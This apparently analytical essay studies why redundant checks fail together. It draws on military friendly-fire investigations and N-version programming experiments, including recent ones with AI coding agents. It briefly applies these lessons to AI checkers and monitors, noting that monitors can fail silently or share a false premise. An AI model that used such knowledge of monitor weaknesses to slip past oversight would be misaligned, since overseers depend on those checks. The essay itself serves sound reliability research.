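The pilots could then identify the helicopters only by sight. Each F-15 made one pass, during which the lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds and his wingman looked for two or three. The accident board found that the pilots were unlikely to have seen the helicopters' markings at that speed, height and distance. The Black Hawks were carrying extra fuel tanks on small wings, which made them resemble Iraq's Russian-made Hind helicopters, which carried weapons in the same place. Leveson and colleagues note that the pilots had trained on pictures, taken from the ground, of Black Hawks without these tanks.

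The lead pilot decided the helicopters were Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. He had not identified them. The lead pilot fired at one and told the wingman to fire at the other.

Investigators disagreed about how much this exchange mattered. The accident board concluded that the lead pilot had reasonably taken the answer as a separate identification. The officer who examined the criminal charges against the wingman thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before he heard the answer. In both accounts there was only one identification, and it was wrong.

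A real second identification might not have helped much either. Both pilots had seen the helicopters briefly from above and believed that no friendly helicopters were there, so they were likely to make the same mistake. The wingman would have been more useful if he had said that he couldn't tell what the helicopters were. Even if they had been Hinds, they might not have been Iraqi, since the lead pilot later acknowledged that they could have been Syrian or Iranian.

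The pilots also had time for a better look. The operation's mission director told GAO that they could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. The task force's commander suspected that rivalry with F-16 pilots had made them hurry. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later, and F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous fighter shootdown.

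Afterwards, commanders put the helicopters' flight times in the daily order, which removed the false belief both pilots had held. They also had white stripes painted on the rotor blades, gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, and required spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode 4 was working before it entered the zone.

### The Gettysburg, check by check

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drones and missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each, about a minute apart. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile struck, and rescuers recovered them. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser's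 crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many conclusions redacted. In its official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy mainly blames poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people who saw a problem did not press their warnings hard enough. Journalists who covered the full release give much more detail about the equipment.

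The Gettysburg had several ways to recognise a returning jet, including Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft automatically exchange their positions and identities. Air Force Times reports that the network had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening, coming back roughly two hours before the shots. Even then, the ship may not have been able to use it to recognise jets, because investigators also listed a problem with the messages in which aircraft report their own position and identity.

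The ship's IFF equipment also had intermittent faults. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it sometimes displayed outdated information or failed to show replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode. The sailors on duty did not know this. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had taken over at a shift change while the jets were flying back.

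Radar coverage was also poor. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An E-2D, the carrier's radar aircraft, was overhead but had trouble with its radar. With continuous coverage, the crew might have followed the jets all the way back and had less reason to mistake them for new arrivals.

The crew could still have identified the contacts from the flight plans. But the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. The air wing's air-defence plan had not reached every unit. The Houthis also responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared on the ship's system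 as "unknown".

People elsewhere in the group soon had better information. At about the time of the shots, the group's legal adviser noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". But the officer supervising the battle for the group's admiral took almost five minutes to order the ship to stop firing.

Investigators put most of the blame on the Gettysburg's captain. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators also found over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Hindsight makes it easier to see which information was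 sufficient, but these findings fit the Patriot cases, in which people were also meant to correct the equipment and mostly relied on it.

### One defect or several?

The Navy later found the same kind of IFF software problem on other ships, and an officer told reporters that it "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". A second warship with the same software could therefore have been a poor check on the Gettysburg's identification, much as the second Patriot battery was on the first. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

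Before the Navy published its findings, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, suggested a more serious common cause. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he writes that three kinds of message could get stuck in a single program on the ship: Mode 5 replies, identity messages from Link 16, and reports from operators who recognise aircraft by their radar emissions. In his account, one of these operators did recognise the jet, but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report never got through.

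Eyer also describes an automatic safeguard. Before firing, the missile system challenges the target in Mode 5 and does not fire if it receives a friendly reply. If the reply got stuck in the program, this safeguard could have failed along with the operators' display, and four apparently separate checks would have depended on one piece of software.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Eyer relied on unnamed informants and also repeats a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all, which would be a different fault. In the published accounts, officials confirm the IFF defect and a problem with Link 16's identity messages but do not trace both to one program.

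### The incidents of 2026

Much less is known about a more recent case. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, early in the war with Iran, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). No official finding on the cause appears to be public.

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes this to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An unnamed official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the F-16, but it is unclear whether they hit it. The investigation is continuing, and until investigators publish more, neither incident is evidence about which checks failed or whether they failed together.

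### Three ways for several checks to fail

The table compares the three documented cases in which the state of each check is reasonably clear.

| Case | Check | State | Input or fault shared with another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Mode 4 IFF | No reply, probably because of a power failure | The computer used the same missing reply to label the aircraft a missile |
| Tornado | Mode 1 IFF | Codes not loaded | Possibly the same power failure |
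| Tornado | Battalion headquarters | Reachable only by relay | Missing communications equipment, which may also have delayed the Mode 1 codes |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | F-15s' IFF | No Mode 1 reply and a one-second Mode 4 reply | Unknown |
| Black Hawks | AWACS crew | Knew of the helicopters but did not warn the pilots | None known |
| Black Hawks | Lead pilot's identification | Wrong | The belief that no friendly helicopters were present |
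| Black Hawks | Wingman's confirmation | No identification made | The same belief, with similar training and a similar view |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF | Intermittent faults, unknown to the sailors on duty | Possibly the same program as Link 16 |
| Gettysburg | Link 16 | Unreliable for weeks | Possibly the same program as IFF |
| Gettysburg | Ship's main radar | Coverage reduced for a helicopter landing | None known |
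| Gettysburg | E-2D's radar | Faulty | None known |
| Gettysburg | Sailors on duty | Believed that IFF and Link 16 were working | Relied on both |

Some of these checks failed through a common cause, such as the Tornado's power failure. A mistaken belief can also be one. The F-15 pilots flew separate aircraft and each looked for himself, but both expected any helicopter in the zone to be hostile. A third pilot who had heard the same briefing would have added little as a check.

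Other checks were missing without anyone realising it. The Gettysburg's sailors thought they had working IFF, and the F-15 lead pilot may have thought he had a second identification. Relying on a missing check is dangerous even if the remaining checks are entirely independent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that IFF fails to identify one friendly aircraft in 100, and that operators working separately misjudge one in ten. If the failures are independent, both checks fail on one aircraft in 1,000. Now suppose that the IFF equipment is also out of order 10% of the time, without the operators' knowledge. IFF then fails on 10.9% of friendly aircraft, and both checks fail on about 11 in 1,000. The danger has grown because IFF is much less reliable than the operators think, even though the two checks' errors are still uncorrelated.

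The danger increases again if the operators treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. If they misjudge half of the friendly aircraft that don't reply, both checks fail for about 5.5% of all friendly aircraft. The operators tend to fail when IFF fails, so an unnoticed outage is a common cause of both failures. This may have happened on the Gettysburg, where the sailors expected a friendly jet to identify itself.

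Finally, separate faults can coincide by chance. The helicopter landing that limited the Gettysburg's radar coverage has no known connection to the trouble with the E-2D's radar. Each made the other more serious, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they tended to occur together.

Of these three patterns, only the common cause is correlated failure in the strict sense, because it is the only one in which one check's failure makes another's more likely. The remedy for a common cause is a check that uses different information. The remedy for an unnoticed outage is an alarm or a regular test, such as the spoken Mode 4 confirmation introduced after the Black Hawk shootdown. More reliable equipment or another independent check will help against coincidence.

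The Gettysburg's failures may have coincided by chance, but its crew and equipment were under strain from the same attack, which could have made several failures more likely at once. One night's record is not enough to establish a correlation or rule it out.

The AWACS crew's failure does not quite fit any of the three patterns. The crew had independent, correct information, as did people on the carrier in 2024, but it did not change what the shooter did. A second check has to be able to stop the action as well as detect the error.

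### What accident records leave out

Investigators usually write up a friendly-fire case because someone fired at a friendly aircraft, which means every check that might have prevented the shot had already failed. If the first check fails and the second works, there is no shootdown and often no report, so the record lacks most of the cases that would show the value of a second check.

The next table shows why this matters for two hypothetical checks that each fail in 1% of a million encounters with friendly aircraft.

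| Outcome | Encounters if the checks fail independently | Encounters if ρ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks fail | 100 | 3,070 |
| Only the first fails | 9,900 | 6,930 |
| Only the second fails | 9,900 | 6,930 |
| Neither fails | 980,100 | 983,070 |

Accident files contain only the top row, where both checks failed. The second check would catch 99% of the first check's failures if the two were independent, and about 69% with a ρ of 0.3, but someone reading only the accident files might conclude that it was useless.

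To calculate ρ, an investigator needs to know how often each check fails, including when the other one works. Knowing the total number of encounters would not be enough. Suppose there were 100 shootdowns in a million encounters. Two independent checks that each fail once in 100 encounters would produce that number, but so would two checks that each fail about once in 3,000, if ρ is 0.3.

In a passage that GAO quotes, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that the operation over northern Iraq had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident before the Black Hawk shootdown. This shows that the checks as a whole rarely failed, but not how often a pilot misidentified an aircraft and someone else corrected the mistake, or how often no mistake arose.

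Near misses would help to fill this gap, but they come to light haphazardly. About a week before the Black Hawk shootdown, F-15 pilots were preparing to attack an Iraqi fighter that they thought was inside the no-fly zone. The command officer aboard the AWACS decided that it was outside the zone and might be bait for a trap. He had to call several times before the pilots broke off. The incident showed that someone in his position could stop an attack, although the aircraft was Iraqi and so he did not prevent friendly fire. Commanders then reminded the F-15 pilots of their duty to report to this officer, but the accident board never learned of the reminder.

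Helicopter pilots had also complained in October 1993 that coalition fighters were locking their radars onto Black Hawks too often, according to a book by the mother of one of the officers killed, which Leveson and colleagues cite. Nobody appears to have counted these lock-ons or recorded what ended each one. The public accounts also do not explain why the Gettysburg held its fire on the third jet. A check may have stopped the ship from firing, or there may have been another reason.

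The same gap makes it hard to judge which faults mattered. An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 mistakes in the Black Hawk case, but some were ordinary. Black Hawk crews often used the wrong Mode 1 code and returned safely, and the Gettysburg had sailed with faulty IFF for weeks. To measure how much such a fault raises the risk, investigators would have to compare the day of the shootdown with similar days without one. They seldom do this, because their task is to explain one event.

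Official findings can also be wrong. The accident board heard 137 witnesses in 42 days, yet its president misunderstood the missing Mode 1 reply. Some of the evidence was weak because the lead pilot had forgotten to switch on his cockpit recorder and both pilots faced possible criminal charges when they testified. The Defense Department later refused to let GAO interview key officials in the disciplinary process. In the Gettysburg case, redactions prevent outsiders from checking many of the Navy's conclusions.

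These records are also an imperfect guide to AI systems. A language model reviewing code doesn't have to compete with an F-16 pilot for a target or identify a helicopter in three seconds, and its developer can often give it more time. The ways the checks failed are more likely to carry over to AI than the pressures on the crews. For example, two AI checkers can depend on the same false statement in their instructions, and a monitor can stop receiving data without anyone noticing.

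Developers can also collect the evidence that accident files lack, because they can rerun a program thousands of times under identical conditions, which air forces cannot do with a real encounter.

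## Do separately written programs fail separately?

Since the 1980s, researchers have run programs written separately by different people on the same inputs to see whether they fail on different inputs.

### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. A computer then runs all N versions on each input and takes the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), began developing the method in 1975. He adapted it from hardware, where engineers install identical spare units to guard against random physical faults. Copies of a program contain the same mistakes, as the loss of Ariane 501 later showed, so he wanted separate teams to write the versions.

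The idea is much older than electronic computers. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, quotes an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner, who recommended having a calculation repeated by "separate and independent computers" (then usually people who did arithmetic), preferably using different methods.

With only two versions there is no majority, but a disagreement still reveals an error. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red when the programs disagreed. One AI model checking another is more like these pairs than like a majority vote.

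If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Some engineers hoped that voting would therefore let them test each version less thoroughly. Knight and Leveson cite one suggestion to get software by mail order from hobbyists.

These hopes depended on what Avizienis called the method's "fundamental conjecture", that separate development "will greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults". To make identical faults less likely, he barred the teams from talking to each other and had a coordinating team answer their questions in writing. The conjecture is hard to test because it gives no figure for the probability. Engineers who multiplied failure rates together were assuming something stricter, that the failures were statistically independent, which an experiment can test.

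Earlier experiments had not tested that assumption. In two of them, the researchers counted an answer as correct whenever both versions agreed, so they could have missed cases where both gave the same wrong answer.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later co-wrote the analysis of the Black Hawk shootdown, chose a problem from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points that represent radar echoes, tests them against 15 conditions and decides whether to unlock the launch button of an anti-missile system. For one condition, for example, it checks whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The program must also report its intermediate results, so it produces 241 yes-or-no answers for each input. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of these answers was wrong or the program crashed.

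Twenty-seven students each wrote a version in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They worked from the same specification, which the experimenters had corrected after an earlier project revealed ambiguities in it. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and asked questions by email.

Knight and Leveson accepted a version only after it had passed 200 random tests. They used different tests for each version, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had been tested several million times. The pair estimated that a real system would take about 20 years to encounter a million unusual radar events like the ones these inputs represented.

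Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. The versions failed on about 700 inputs on average, and the worst failed on 9,656.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives 127 as the number expected from the versions' separate failure rates if they failed independently. The standard deviation of that prediction is about 11, so the observed number was roughly 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson needed an excess of only 2.33 standard deviations to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

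At least three versions failed on 704 of these inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, fewer than one such input would be expected in a million. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs.

Having programmers at different universities gave little protection against shared failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, they would have coincided less than once on average. The correlation between their errors (ρ) was about 0.59, the highest for any pair from different universities. If version 20 had checked version 8, it would have been wrong every time version 8 was. With the roles reversed, version 8 would have been wrong on 35% of version 20's failures.

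The experimenters found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of these faults involved more than one version. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed on every input where the second did.

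Versions with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

Knight and Leveson concluded that the programs did not fail independently on this problem, and that other problems might give different results. They also concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless. They recommended waiting for more evidence before using it where lives were at stake.

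### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment was not a fair test of the method. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written nearly five years after the first results appeared.

Critics objected that the programmers were students working on a class project. According to the reply, the critics had used students too, though they had paid them. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, but that person's version still tended to fail on the same inputs as one written by a Virginia student with no professional experience. A single case cannot show how professional teams would compare, but they would not necessarily share fewer failures, since the mistakes of less experienced programmers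 may be more scattered.

The critics also considered the programming problem too small. Knight and Leveson's programs averaged 554 lines, compared with 1,288 for the Pascal program in a newer UCLA experiment. Both were tiny by industrial standards, so the newer experiment was hardly better evidence about large systems.

Avizienis objected mainly to the development method. He thought his own process, applied rigorously, would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that they had isolated their programmers at least as well, since some were 3,000 miles apart. They also argued that the UCLA process left the versions less room to differ, because its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms as well as results. Their own six-page specification described only what the program had to do.

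This answered the charge of carelessness well, especially since their versions failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. But it did not show how Avizienis's process would have performed on the same problem. That required a controlled comparison, and nobody had made one at the time.

The critics also said that UCLA had obtained different results, but the experiments measured different things. In the newer UCLA experiment, researchers counted identical faults and found only one identical pair among 82 faults that they removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson counted coincident failures, in which programs fail on the same input. Two quite different faults, in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause such failures.

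Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make similar errors, and objected that Knight and Leveson had counted every case in which a majority failed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has also failed, because it cannot supply the answer it was built to supply. That is reasonable for a flight-control computer, which has to keep working. Joseph's distinction is more useful for a checker, which has done its job if it disagrees with a wrong answer, even when its own answer is also wrong. For a pair of programs, the number of times both fail on the same input is therefore an upper limit on the number of times they agree on a wrong answer.

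### The NASA and Hong Kong experiments

Critics complained that Knight and Leveson had studied only one problem, and the best response was to study another. In 1985, NASA sponsored an experiment in which 20 two-person teams at four American universities each wrote a navigation program to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might have failed. The teams found the specification hard to follow and sent in more than 200 questions about it, according to *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance*.

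Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues analysed the finished programs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). The programs ran on more than 900,000 test inputs, and again they did not fail independently. Kelly, one of the critics, was among the researchers.

Some details favour Avizienis, however. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 61 distinct faults in a set of 20 such programs, and only seven of those faults were shared. One or more of these affected as many as 14 programs, but most were trivial and ordinary testing could easily detect them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Better testing and a clearer specification might therefore have prevented much of the overlap.

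In 2002, 34 teams of four students at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the same navigation program in C from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, compared the two projects. During acceptance testing, five kinds of shared fault from the American project turned up again. For example, eleven American teams and, 17 years later, four Hong Kong teams left out the required step of keeping only the lowest 12 bits of each sensor reading.

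The finished Hong Kong programs did much better, with 30 of the 34 passing all 100,000 further tests. The other four had 57 coincident failures, each involving two programs. Cai and colleagues do not report how many would be expected if the programs failed independently, but their published failure counts imply about 63, so 57 is no more than chance would produce.

The individual pairs still did not fail independently. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, when chance would give about eight. Versions 22 and 29 mostly failed in different kinds of situation, so they never failed together, when chance would give about 17 joint failures. The excess in one pair and the shortage in the other roughly cancelled out. With only four faulty programs, luck may explain much of the result, and one of the four, version 34, was so badly written that it contained hand-entered answers to particular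 test cases.

Cai and colleagues estimate that voting among three versions reduced failures by a factor of 900 to 20,000. This estimate is too high because it divides the 57 coincident failures by the number of possible groups of three. Any two versions belong to 32 of those groups, and if both fail, the majority fails in all 32. Correcting for this gives a factor of about 450, which is still a large improvement.

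### Three ordinary versions or one good one?

Voting can be worthwhile even when failures are correlated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated how often a majority would fail in every possible group of three of Knight and Leveson's versions. A single version failed on an average of 698 inputs in a million, and a majority of three failed on 37. That is a 19-fold improvement, though independent failures would have given an improvement of about 640-fold.

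Les Hatton used this kind of comparison in a 1997 article to defend N-version programming. Suppose a developer can afford either three ordinary versions or one version built with the whole budget. If voting makes failures 19 times rarer, the single version is the better choice only if it is more than 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one. Hatton judged that state-of-the-art software was not that much more reliable. He also expected the benefit of voting to grow as the versions became more reliable.

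Littlewood and colleagues tested this last assumption on existing data. They removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's versions one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The improvement from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then generally rose, reaching 92-fold after 15. On the whole, these results support Hatton.

The NASA results suggested the opposite. The experimenters tested the programs under six conditions with different numbers of failed sensors. In the condition where single programs were most reliable, with 38 failures per million inputs, voting only halved the failure rate. In the two conditions where they were least reliable, voting cut the rate by factors of 64 and 12. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer Hatton's question. Their preliminary modelling suggested that dependence between versions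 could grow or shrink as reliability improved.

Testing may remove scattered mistakes more easily than shared ones, which could explain the NASA pattern. Knight and Leveson had suggested the same reason for the many common faults in their own programs. If so, better programs could have fewer failures but share a larger proportion of them. A developer therefore cannot assume that voting will help strong programs as much as it helped weak ones.

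Others doubted that writing several versions was worth the money. The computer scientist Lui Sha argued in 2001 that a team with limited time should almost always write one version rather than three, according to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009). Much of this debate was about the cost of hiring several teams, which AI has now greatly reduced.

### AI agents repeat the 1986 experiment

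An AI coding agent is a language model with software that lets it write, run and correct programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to such agents. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the rejected attempts produced no usable program or crashed at once, and only four gave wrong answers.

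The researchers then ran the 48 accepted programs on one million inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the average was 387 failures per program, about half the figure for the students in 1986. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, which is 29 standard deviations above the 115 or so expected if they had failed independently.

The observed number was 3.7 times the prediction, compared with about ten times in 1986. The lower ratio doesn't show that the agents' failures were closer to independent, because the published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Of those 18, 16 failed on no other inputs, so the correlation (ρ) between any two of the 16 was exactly 1.

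Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle passing through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes reported that the points did not fit when they did. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their explanation is convincing for a smaller group of failures involving angles, where the wording allowed two methods that round differently. The circle mistake looks more like an ordinary error that many models happen to make.

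Changing the agent or the language reduced identical failures only a little. Among pairs in which both programs had some failures, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. The figures were about 63% for pairs in the same language and 55% for pairs in different languages. Which agent was used may have mattered more, since none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed.

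Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The table compares their result with two of the earlier experiments. All figures are averages per million inputs. The last column and the Hong Kong figure for a majority of three are calculated from the published failure counts.

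| Programmers | One program fails | Majority of three fails | Majority of three, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Virginia and California, 1986 | 698 | 37 | about 1 |
| Student teams in Hong Kong, 2002 (a different problem) | 1,391 | about 3 | about 3 |
| AI coding agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 | about 0.3 |

Voting removed two-thirds of the agents' failures, but it would have removed almost all of them if the programs had failed independently. Part of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, not far above the average of 131 with voting. A developer who found and discarded the poor program would have gotten much of the benefit without voting.

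Voting can also make matters worse. If a correct program shares a group with two that contain the circle mistake, it loses the vote on all 419 inputs. A similar problem arises when one program checks another. If one of the 18 programs that fail on these inputs is checked against a program chosen at random from the other 47, there is a 36% chance that the checker will also fail on all 419.

The experiment covers only one problem, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. It cannot show how much of the overlap was particular to this specification, or how much the results would vary if the same agents tried again.

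### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used many more problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three styles of instruction. They collected five programs for each combination of model, problem, language and instruction style, or about 200,000 in all. They discarded the 41% that failed at least one of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem, including edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

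For each pair of faulty programs, the researchers compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each had failed. The overlap was significantly greater than chance for 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases. The calculation treats all tests within each group as equally difficult, so some of this overlap may come from hard tests rather than shared mistakes. Either way, a developer who relies on a second program gets less protection than if the programs failed independently.

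Majority voting improved reliability modestly. The study counts a program, or a group of programs, as correct on a problem only if it passes every test. Average reliability on this measure rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that groups of three achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%.

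Using different models helped most. Groups of three programs achieved 44% of the possible gain when the programs came from different models, and 27% when they came from the same model. Using more than one programming language raised that share from 37% to 44%, and varying the instructions made little difference. Programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair of models with the least correlated failures, achieved 59% in groups of three and 69% in groups of five.

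Even so, no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, while the best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. The model that fails most independently of a strong model may make too many mistakes to be a useful voter.

The researchers also examined roughly 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most wrongly used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Nogueira and colleagues call this an illusion of diversity. The diversity is still useful for checking, because two programs based on the same misunderstanding can expose each other's errors if they fail on different inputs.

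These effects may be larger or smaller in other software or with stronger models. The researchers left out the largest models, partly because of cost, and excluded problems that nearly all or very few programs solved. They argue that contest problems should make failures more independent, because each problem has a clear specification and one correct behaviour. Larger projects might therefore produce more correlated failures, although they also give programmers more ways to differ.

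### Correlated failures and useful redundancy

The experiments support the claim that separately written programs do not fail independently, but not the claim that extra versions are useless. Even in Hong Kong, where the total number of coincident failures was close to the prediction that assumed independence, individual pairs of programs departed from it. But in every experiment where researchers measured the effect of voting, a majority vote of three programs failed less often than the average single program.

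The average program is a low standard, since a developer would prefer the best one. No vote could have improved on the 27 agent-written programs that never failed, but those were hard to identify in advance. All 48 had passed 200 acceptance tests, including the 18 that failed together on 419 inputs. A developer who picked one accepted program at random had a 44% chance of choosing one that would later fail. A random group of three had a 32% chance that its majority would fail on at least one input.

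Unless the programs fail independently, developers also cannot calculate a system's reliability from the programs' separate failure rates. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. Knight and Leveson objected most strongly to relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability. US aviation regulators expect critical aircraft systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and nobody had shown that the method could guarantee that.

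## Why do independently built systems fail on the same cases?

Knight and Leveson's students worked on opposite sides of the United States, yet their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. The simplest explanation is that most programmers find the same inputs hard, so their programs tend to fail on those inputs even if the programmers never speak to each other.

### The Eckhardt–Lee theory

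Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a formula a year before Knight and Leveson published their results. Their theory starts with everyone who might write a program to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) (theta) is the proportion of these people whose programs would fail on it. Littlewood and colleagues call θ(x) the *difficulty* of the input. In this theory, hiring two teams and keeping them apart amounts to picking two programs at random from all those these people might write.

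On an input of difficulty θ(x), each program fails with probability θ(x). Because the developer picked them separately, both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². On any one input, therefore, the failures are independent. But inputs vary in difficulty, and the overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ² over all the inputs that the programs meet in use:

joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

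E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. E[θ] is the failure rate of an average program, so its square is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult. When it is positive, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts.

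Eckhardt and Lee compare this with tossing two coins. Suppose each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails on 26% of tosses (the average of 16% and 36%), not 25%. The coins have no effect on each other, but a tail on one makes it more likely that the 60% condition holds, and therefore that the other coin also lands tails.

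The formula describes the average over many possible pairs. A particular pair may never fail together, as was the case with versions 22 and 29 in the Hong Kong experiment.

### How much varying difficulty matters

As an invented example, suppose that 99% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.001 and the other 1% have a difficulty of 0.1. Then:

- E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199
- E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.1² ≈ 0.000101
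- (E[θ])² ≈ 0.000004

A single version fails on about 0.2% of inputs. Two versions fail together on about 101 inputs in a million, roughly 25 times the four expected if their failures were independent.

Before either version runs, an input has a 1% chance of being hard. Once one version has failed on it, that chance is about 50%, because half of all failures come from the hard inputs. The chance that the other version also fails therefore rises from 0.2% to about 5%.

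The excess in real programs can be just as large. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that an average pair of their versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, 36 times the roughly 0.36 expected if failures were independent. The number of inputs on which at least two versions failed was ten times what independence would give. The pairwise excess is larger because an input on which eight versions fail counts once in that total but 28 times when counted by pairs.

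In the invented example, the error correlation ρ is only about 0.05. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe joint failures, because the chance of a joint failure varies from input to input. If hard inputs became ten times as common, the same pair would fail together about ten times as often, and ρ would rise to about 0.08 without any change in either program. A ρ measured on easy test questions may therefore be lower than the ρ on harder questions.

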